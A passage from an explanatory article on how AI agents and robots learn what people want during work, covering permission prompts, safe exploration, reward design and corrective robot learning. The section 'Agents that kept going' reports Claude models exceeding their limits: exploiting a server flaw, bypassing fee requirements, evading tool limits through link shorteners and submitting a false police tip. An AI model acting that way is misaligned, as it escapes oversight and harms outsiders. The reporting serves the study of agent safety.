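The agent can offer a default that stands unless the person changes it: "At five I'll book the hotel near the office, unless you'd prefer the beach." In the hotel example, where the agent believes there is a 70% chance that the person prefers the office hotel, the person would have to reply only 30% of the time. But a person who doesn't reply may not have seen the message, so defaults suit bookings with free cancellation much better than nonrefundable ones.

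Finally, the agent can keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, as Shah's robot did when it made the pie crust. If a reply takes 40 minutes and the agent has 30 minutes of such work, it sits idle for only 10 minutes. The person also feels less pressure to answer at once.

These measures matter more as agents work for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a stretch. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The person is probably still watching after 45 seconds but has probably started something else by 45 minutes.

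### Approval without reading

Coding agents ask for permission as well as clarification. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent may show the person what it is about to do and wait for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since most commands are harmless. A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

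Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Low stakes could explain a low rejection rate throughout, but they don't so easily explain why the rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

An approval like this tells the agent very little. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and people approve all the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved command is dangerous is

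0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99) = 0.87%

compared with 1% before anyone looked at it. After 50 prompts, approval lowers the chance only to 0.95%. A reviewer who caught 90% of dangerous commands would lower it to 0.1%.

The same problem affects an agent that tries to learn what the person wants. If someone would click "yes" regardless, the likelihood of a yes is the same for every θ, and the agent should not update its belief. An agent that treats each click as a considered choice could become very confident that the person wants it to install new software. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

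A "no" can be hard to interpret too. When a person denies an agent's request, the agent typically looks for another way to do the same thing. This is useful if the person objected only to the method, but it can feel like overreach if they objected to the aim.

Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

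Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to. By the entropy formula used earlier, a yes or no to a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits of information, compared with up to 0.19 bits for a permission request. One plan review can therefore be worth more than several permission requests, though a person who approves a plan may still need to see an irreversible step before it happens.

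### How people supervise deployed agents

Many users have chosen to skip at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code compared new and experienced users:

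| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the person interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Here a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the figures as people switching from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier result that corrections can burden people less than questions. But users had to approve each action by default at the time, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users from the start.

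People in this data often interrupted to give the agent information it needed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the person wanted something different partway through.

Claude also stopped by itself, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the most common reasons it stopped:

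| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Vague requests and choices between approaches, which mostly concern what the person wants, account for 48%. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Claude itself assigned the reasons. The figures come from one company's coding tool, so they may not apply to agents that book travel or manage email.

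### Paying in advance

Learning before deployment moves much of this burden to other people. RLHF annotators are paid to compare answers, so the comparisons don't interrupt another task. If each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts took an annotator two minutes, the total would be 1,100 hours, or about four seconds per user for a million users. That is little time for learning preferences that most users share, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular traveler wants to sleep in.

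An initial questionnaire can find that out, but it puts the burden back on the user. Suppose it has 20 questions. Let a be the time to answer one question and s the time to recover from an interruption. The questionnaire takes s + 20a, while one question in each of N tasks takes N(s + a). The questionnaire is cheaper when

N > (s + 20a) / (s + a)

With a at half a minute, the result depends heavily on s:

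| Recovery time | 20 questions at the start | One question during a task | Questionnaire is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 21 tasks |
| 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 tasks |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2 tasks |

Someone chatting with an assistant needs almost no time to recover from a question, so it takes a long time for a questionnaire to save them more time than they spent filling it out. Someone whose agent works in the background reaches that point quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one question an hour and 2.5 minutes per question, they would lose 50 minutes a week, and more if they ran several agents or supervised a fleet of robots.

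The calculation assumes that the questionnaire replaces every later question. If it replaces only half of them, the number of tasks needed doubles, from about five to ten in the middle row. People may not know in advance how they would trade price against comfort, and their answers may not suit a later situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) raises the same concern about permissions that people set in advance.

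The calculation also assumes that an agent without a questionnaire has to ask something in every task. If it remembers answers, it needs to ask about each preference only once, when that preference first matters. With a two-minute recovery time, four such questions take ten minutes, less than the 12-minute questionnaire, however many tasks follow. The questionnaire saves time only if at least five of its 20 questions would have come up anyway. A hotel-booking assistant could ask about budget and location at the start, and ask about traveling with a dog only if the user has one.

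## When trying things out harms the user

An assistant that doesn't ask what a user wants can still learn through exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn from its result. Some exploration is harmless, such as offering a traveler an early flight to see whether they object, but deleting a folder of family photos to see whether the user objects would cause harm.

Most theory about learning by trial and error limits only a system's average loss. It gives no protection against harm that nobody can undo, because later successes don't make up for that harm.

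### Small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A typical guarantee for a learning algorithm is that its average regret per step goes to zero over time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result for assistance games is of this kind, with the players' reward measured against 63% of the best possible (a coincidence). Such a guarantee allows disaster even if the agent keeps getting safer. In this made-up example, the agent's risk is 1% at the first step and then falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the step:

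| Steps | Average risk per step | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | nearly 100% |

The average risk goes to zero, as the guarantee requires, but the total keeps growing.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) traces the problem to assumptions that rule out lasting damage. In some standard models, the agent's actions have no permanent effect. In others, the agent can recover from any mistake, or someone returns it to the starting state after each attempt, as when a video game restarts after a crash. A developer can arrange this in a lab, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations in use. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, so a personal assistant that lost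 the photos would have caused one.

### A model in which risks multiply

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor, a person it can ask for help. Each step works like this:

1. The agent observes its current situation.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that.
3. The step has a payoff μ between 0 and 1. This is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

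The agent has to get through every step, so the payoffs multiply:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If the mentor's payoff is 0.99999 at every step and the agent's is 0.999, then over 1,000 steps the mentor has a 99% chance and the agent a 37% chance, so the regret is 0.62.

The agent never sees the payoffs. If it deletes an unlabeled folder and nobody complains, that doesn't show whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in five. It can learn only from the mentor's answers. This is in-task learning, but the agent learns what the mentor would do without estimating a reward function.

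Plaut and colleagues want an agent that is safe and eventually needs little help. As the number of steps grows, its total regret and the share of steps at which it asks for help should both go to zero.

### Why this is impossible in general

No algorithm can both ask its mentor rarely and avoid catastrophe in every environment. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if each situation is just a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the whole sequence in advance.

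The proof constructs an environment in which the agent fails. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and which one is safe doesn't depend on the other sections. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how quickly the risk can change. Because the risk returns to zero at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

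Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections. There it has to guess, so it is wrong at about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of getting through all of them is roughly

e^(−450,000 / 40,000) = e^(−11.25)

or about 1 in 77,000.

The proof requires the number of sections, f, to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With only a few hundred sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, one for each step, every mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A suitable f always exists if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero.

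This is a worst case, since few people want opposite things in thousands of nearly identical situations. But the proof shows that an agent can't become both safe and independent unless the mentor's choices follow some pattern.

### Two assumptions that make it possible

Plaut and colleagues' first assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, suppose the mentor approves every hotel room below some price limit. If the mentor approves a room at €300, they would also approve one at €200, so one answer settles many cases. In the impossibility proof, each answer settles only the section it concerns.

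Even a price limit can be hard to learn if an adversary always picks the next price from the range that is still uncertain. For sets of policies like this one, Plaut and colleagues also require some randomness in the situations, so that no narrow range comes up too often. (In technical terms, the set of policies must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension combined with this randomness. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies can combine arbitrary answers.)

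The second assumption is local generalization, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier one, then

|safety in x of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If the mentor once archived last year's electricity bills, archiving last year's gas bills should be nearly as safe. Without an assumption like this, a single wrong action could be fatal even in the most familiar situation. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't always do this, even with a learnable mentor.

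Their algorithm uses both assumptions:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different action. This part is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.
2. At the other steps, it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and checks what action that policy proposes.
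3. It looks through its record for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too different, the agent asks the mentor and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

An agent can fail the check in step 3 even if it has seen similar situations before. An agent that has handled hundreds of photo folders still has to ask before deleting one if the mentor has never deleted anything like it.

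The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they are enough for the regret and the share of steps with a question to go to zero, but the speed depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million steps, these factors are:

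| Measurements per situation | Factor for regret | Factor for share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The figures show how quickly the bounds improve and are not predictions for a real agent. The last row is still discouraging, because bringing the factor for questions down to 0.10 takes a million steps with one measurement but 10⁴² with ten, and a language model represents a piece of text with thousands of numbers. A real agent may do much better than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

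The mentor is another weak point. An agent that asks for help at a tenth of a million steps asks 100,000 questions, and the model assumes that the mentor answers the last as reliably as the first. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may meet the guarantee and still be unsafe.

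The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues suggest using existing software that detects unusual inputs. But a situation can look ordinary and still differ in the one way that matters, for example when the address book contains two people named Maria.

### When there is no way back

So far, the agent has only had to avoid catastrophe, and the mentor's performance has been judged on the situations the agent encounters. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies a harder problem, in which the agent also has to earn reward, its actions can permanently cut it off from parts of the world, and nobody resets it.

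A choice called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can only guess which is which.

Some earlier research avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell then performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices. By this standard, an agent that enters Hell gets less reward than the mentor at every later step, so average regret can't go to zero unless the chance of entering Hell does too.

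They prove that an algorithm can achieve this while the share of steps on which it asks a question also goes to zero. The proof relies on local generalization and the usual assumptions about what an agent can learn, and it allows infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

In a surprising step, the proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward, without any changes. This doesn't hold for a single environment, where a car could avoid crashing by staying parked and never reach its destination. But the guarantee has to cover every environment that fits the assumptions, including some where staying parked is the catastrophe, so the agent can't meet it by doing nothing and has to act much as the mentor would.

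The agent in this model starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues leave adding data collected beforehand to future work. Such data might answer many of the early questions before the agent meets its user.

### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar things

An agent that has nobody to ask, or no time to wait for an answer, can still avoid risks it doesn't understand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to identify those risks.

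In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, then sends it into a world that also contains lava. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava because she never thought of it, so the robot drives straight through it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, to be read in light of the maps she had in mind:

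P(written reward function | true one) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behavior it produces on the test maps)

This is the choice rule from the flight example, except that Alice is choosing a reward function instead of a flight. There was no lava on her maps, so a reward function that penalized lava heavily would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignored it. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

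A belief this wide changes the robot's behavior only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The short route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while the long route takes eight steps and avoids it. The robot considers three equally likely values for crossing lava:

| Value of crossing lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
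| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −4 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes average reward takes the short route, as it would if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot goes around because it chooses the route with the best worst case.

They tested the method on simulated maps where 5% of the cells were lava, and the robot reliably avoided the lava when it could recognize each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings per cell, but it still did better than a robot that took Alice's reward function literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

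Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Their method also requires one of the robot's hypotheses to be close to the true reward function, and it works poorly if the sensor readings can't express what matters. Finally, it needs a safe fallback. One version of the planner tends to keep the robot where it is when it is very uncertain, but stopping isn't safe on a highway, and a travel assistant that does nothing may miss the last seat.

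The method has a more basic limitation for an assistant learning about one person. The robot is uncertain about lava because Alice's tests didn't include it, but her tests of a travel assistant probably would include early flights. If she assumed that everyone tolerates them, the method gives the assistant little reason to suspect that this traveler doesn't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that fixing such errors would require asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea by having the system ask the designer to compare reward functions.

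### Asking about things that haven't happened

A person can also judge harmful behavior without anyone suffering it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) first train a simulator on recorded data. The system uses the simulator to generate imagined sequences of events and asks a person to label them, for example by marking a car crash as bad. It then trains a reward model on these labels before acting in the real world.

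The system chooses some sequences to show the person because its current reward model scores them very highly. Showing these can reveal that the model overrates a bad outcome. The system chooses others because the model scores them very low, because several versions of the model disagree on them, or because they are unlike anything the person has labeled so far.

In an imagined sequence, the trip assistant might buy a nonrefundable ticket for Saturday an hour before the traveler mentions a meeting on Friday. The traveler can object to this without losing any money.

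The main limitation is the simulator, which is unlikely to model lava realistically if the recorded data contains nothing like it. The method is therefore weakest where cautious planning is most useful. It also takes the person's time, some of it spent on events that would never have occurred. As with a questionnaire, people may judge a description differently from the real thing. For example, a six-hour layover may seem acceptable until the person is in an airport at two in the morning.

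### Agents that kept going

Caution and questions help only if the agent stops when it should. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models did not stop. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a token or fee requirement to reach data. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

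Anthropic describes most of this behavior as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

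The report shows that an agent may continue when it could have stopped, but the incidents were not an experiment on learning preferences. Anthropic did not set out to measure whether Claude was unsure what anyone wanted, or whether it would have behaved better if it could have asked. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it reviewed, so the report can't show how common the behavior is.

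The false tip also shows how local generalization could fail. A police tip form has a few text boxes and a submit button, much like a hotel's contact form. An agent that measured similarity by page layout could find plenty of forms that people had wanted it to submit, and so submit the tip without asking. To avoid this, its measure of similarity would have to reflect what happens after someone reads the submitted form.

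### People who never agreed to take part

In the flight example, the traveler who puts up with a bad offer also benefits from what the assistant learns. But the harm often falls on people other than the user. The Philadelphia police stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and none of these people had asked Claude for anything.

An assistance game doesn't count such people unless the user cares about them, because the only reward in the game is the one that the user and the assistant share. The hotel example shows what this leaves out. When the traveler was sure to catch a wrong booking, asking first paid only if the question's burden c was below 0.3k, where k was the effort of a correction. Now suppose that each canceled booking also costs the hotel h. Counting that cost, the assistant should ask when

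c < 0.3 × (k + h)

With k = 0.1 and h = 1, the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.33. A question with a burden of 0.1 is then worth asking, even though the traveler would be better off if the assistant guessed. The assistant can't learn h from the traveler's corrections, because they reflect only the traveler's trouble. Someone has to put h into the reward function or forbid the behavior.

Exploration can also shift harm from one user to another. Suppose the assistant sends one traveler through an unfamiliar airport to find out whether the connection is reliable. If that traveler loses 5 points and each of the next 1,000 bookings improves by 0.01 points, later users gain 10 points in total. An assistant that maximized the total across all users would run the trial, even though this traveler gets almost nothing in return and may not know about it. If the developer also trains the model on users' approval,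 mistakes can spread to people who never gave any feedback.

Learning before deployment avoids experimenting on customers, but it protects outsiders only if the tests can't reach them. The false tip came from a test run. In a separate cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

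## Robots that learn from people while they work

A person standing next to a robot can often correct a mistake as it happens by pushing the robot's arm, answering its questions or taking over the controls. Robots can also learn by watching a person do their own share of a job.

### A push as evidence

Most robot arms that work near people respond to a push like a spring. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Engineers call this impedance control. It is safe, but if the arm is carrying a mug too high, the person has to hold it down all the way across the table. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong.

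Their robot scores a path by adding up features such as height along it and multiplying each total by a weight in θ. It then works as follows:

1. The robot plans the path with the highest score and starts to follow it.
2. When a person pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path they want. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push, spreading the change smoothly over nearby points and leaving the two ends where they were.
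3. It compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths and shifts its weights:

   new θ = old θ + α × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

The number α controls how much the robot learns from one push.
4. It replans the rest of the movement with the new weights and carries on.

Here is one update with made-up numbers. The robot is about to carry a mug past five points above a table. The robot's features are the total height at those points, in meters, and the time taken, in seconds. It starts with a weight of 0 on height and −0.1 on time.

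| Path | Total height | Time | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (60 cm) | 3.0 | 10 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Low (20 cm) | 1.0 | 12 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

The robot chooses the high path because it is faster. A person then pushes the arm down, which lowers three of the path's five points by 10, 20 and 10 cm. The total height falls by 0.4 m and the time stays the same. With α = 1, the weight on height changes from 0 to −0.4, which makes the low path better. The robot now carries the mug at 20 cm, although the person pushed it down only to 40 cm, because it has learned that lower is better but not how low the person wanted the mug to go.

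Learning a weight instead of a path also helps the robot generalize. If someone pushes it away from one obstacle, it will keep farther from the next one too.

The update follows from the choice rule in the flight example, with a penalty for changing the path because pushing takes effort. Tracking a belief over all possible weights would be too slow for a moving arm, so the robot keeps only its best estimate. It also plans as if it will know the true weights a moment later, so it never acts in order to learn. Unlike Shah's pie-baking robot, it would not stop after the crust to wait for Alice's answer. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the work, compared the shortcut with a more complete calculation in simulation and found a negligible difference in performance.

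Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The robot arm carried a cup in three tasks, with a different fault in each: it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. Each person attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded and then resumed its old plan.

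In all three tasks, people used less force and spent less time pushing the learning robot, and its path was closer to the intended one. The differences in effort were clearer than the difference in the result. By a standard conversion of the published test statistics, the type of robot explains about 43% of the variation in force and 39% in pushing time, but only 16% in how far the path was from the intended one. That analysis treats the 120 attempts as separate cases even though they came from ten people, so it overstates how much independent evidence there is. Participants also rated both robots out of 7:

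| Rating | Yields, then resumes its old plan | Learns from the push |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was no easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The study provides less evidence about personal preferences than these ratings suggest. Participants may have wanted different things, and the researchers could not observe those wishes, so the researchers chose the correct behavior and demonstrated it first. The robot also had only two features to consider, its speed and the one that mattered for the task.

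### When one push changes too much

When people push a robot arm, they usually change more than they want to. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2018) describes follow-up research on this problem.

Suppose the robot in the example also has a weight of −0.5 on tilt, which makes it keep the mug upright. As the person presses down, they accidentally twist the arm, and the total tilt along the bent path rises by 0.3. The update changes the weight on tilt from −0.5 to −0.2. The robot now carries the mug lower, as the person wanted, but it also penalizes tilt less, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee.

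Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. In the example, height changed more than tilt (0.4 versus 0.3), so the robot updates only its weight on height. The person can still correct the tilt a moment later.

This rule can fail when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the twist had raised the tilt by 0.5, the robot would have stopped taking tilt into account and learned nothing about height. The result also depends on how the designer scales the features, since there is no natural way to compare centimeters with degrees.

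### When the robot lacks the right feature

A harder problem arises when the person cares about something the robot doesn't represent. Suppose the robot represents only the mug's height and its distance from the laptop, and someone pushes the arm aside because the coffee is steaming in their face. The push also happens to lower the mug slightly, so the robot infers that the person wants it lower.

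Tracking uncertainty doesn't help when the true explanation isn't among the hypotheses, as with the traveler who had to take a child to school. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well it can explain each push, and learn less from pushes it explains badly.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) suggests a way to measure this. People usually make changes without wasting effort, so if a much easier push would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows, the person probably meant something else, or nothing. In the steam example, the person might push sideways with 10 newtons and lower the mug by 2 cm, when pressing down with 2 newtons would have lowered it just as far. The robot should therefore doubt that the push was about height.

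By ignoring the push, the robot avoids learning the wrong lesson, but the steam is still in the person's face. They have to hold the arm away, just as they would with a robot that doesn't learn. A clumsy person may also push inefficiently when they do mean to lower the mug, and the robot would then discount a correction it should have used.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey train a neural network to score the person's path higher than slightly altered versions of it, so the robot doesn't need a fixed list of features. The network can also learn from full demonstrations and from people's rankings of several paths. In their main example, a robot attaches a leg to a chair and can learn that the angle of the leg matters even if nobody programmed a feature for it. In their experiments, the method learned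 tasks more accurately than earlier approaches, particularly when the task was new or unexpected. But a network has many more weights than a short list of features, so a single push is consistent with many more explanations of what the person wants.

### Asking which action the person prefers

A robot can sometimes avoid misreading what a person wants by asking before it acts. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a system that asks people to choose between two possible next actions. It first learns in simulation how good each action would be for many different kinds of user. At each step of a task, it estimates the value of information for a range of such questions. It asks the best one if that value is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise takes the action that looks best on average.

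In a driving simulation, for example, the car is behind a slower vehicle and can't move left. An aggressive driver would want to overtake on the right, while a cautious one would rather slow down. The car can't tell which kind of driver it has, and its next move depends on the answer, so it asks.

Like REVOIR, the calculation looks only one question ahead, which undervalues waiting. It also scores each action as if the car will know what the driver wants from then on, which overestimates the value of acting without an answer. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel out, because the car can often ask again when its uncertainty becomes important.

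A study with 22 people compared this system with two simpler ones. One asked when it was uncertain how good its best action was, and the other asked at random times.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions that repeated the one before | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
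| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The system did best on every measure, but its lead over the uncertainty method was statistically significant for only one of the five ratings, the one about important decision points. The uncertainty method was also a weak baseline because more than 80% of its questions repeated the previous one, and a rule against repetition would have removed most of them.

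The system also assumes that people answer instantly. A car moving at 25 meters per second, within the range participants could choose, travels 75 meters while its passenger thinks for three seconds. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting useful questions several steps ahead to give people more time.

The method also ran on a real robot arm, which pushed a cup to a spot given only to the program that answered the method's questions. Because a program stood in for a person, the test shows that the method can control a real arm but not that people can answer its questions. People may find it hard to choose between two small arm movements without a picture of where each one leads.

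### Why robots need help with their own mistakes

Some robots learn by copying people instead of estimating a reward function. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a policy on recorded demonstrations. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from one. After a small error, the robot is in a situation it wasn't trained on, where further errors are more likely.

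Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of an error at each of 100 steps. On average, it makes one error if it recovers at once, but about 37 if it gets every step wrong after its first error.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the missing examples. The robot runs its own policy, the teacher gives the correct action for the situations the robot gets into, and the robot trains on the old and new examples together. It then repeats the process with the improved policy. This teaches the robot to recover from its own mistakes, but the teacher has to provide input all the time, and a poorly trained robot could break something during training.

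Later versions let the teacher take control for short periods. They differ mainly in who decides when:

- **The person decides.** In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), the person watches the robot and takes over when they think it needs help.
- **The robot decides.** SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger builds on this but keeps the person in control for longer each time, so that control changes hands less often.

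Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that a difference between two actions is a poor guide to danger, because a gripper can take many routes through empty space but has to be precise when closing on an object. Their robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, or when it estimates that its chance of finishing the task is low, even if the situation is familiar. It detects unfamiliar situations by training several copies of its policy and checking whether they disagree.

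The user chooses roughly how often the robot may ask for help, and the robot sets its thresholds to match. With a target of 1%, it asks when the novelty or risk is among the highest 1% it has encountered. The robot takes back control once its action is close to the person's and the risk is below its usual level.

### Success rates and the cost of switching

Hoque and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations. The counts below are averages per successful training run:

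| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Actions by the person | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | – | 24% | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger's robot learned the most, but its teacher also steered more than twice as much as HG-DAgger's. The extra data can't fully explain the result, and the timing of the help seems to matter too. A version that used only risk collected 35 actions per run and one that used only novelty collected 8, yet both succeeded only 49% of the time.

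Whether ThriftyDAgger reduces the person's work depends on how disruptive it is to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

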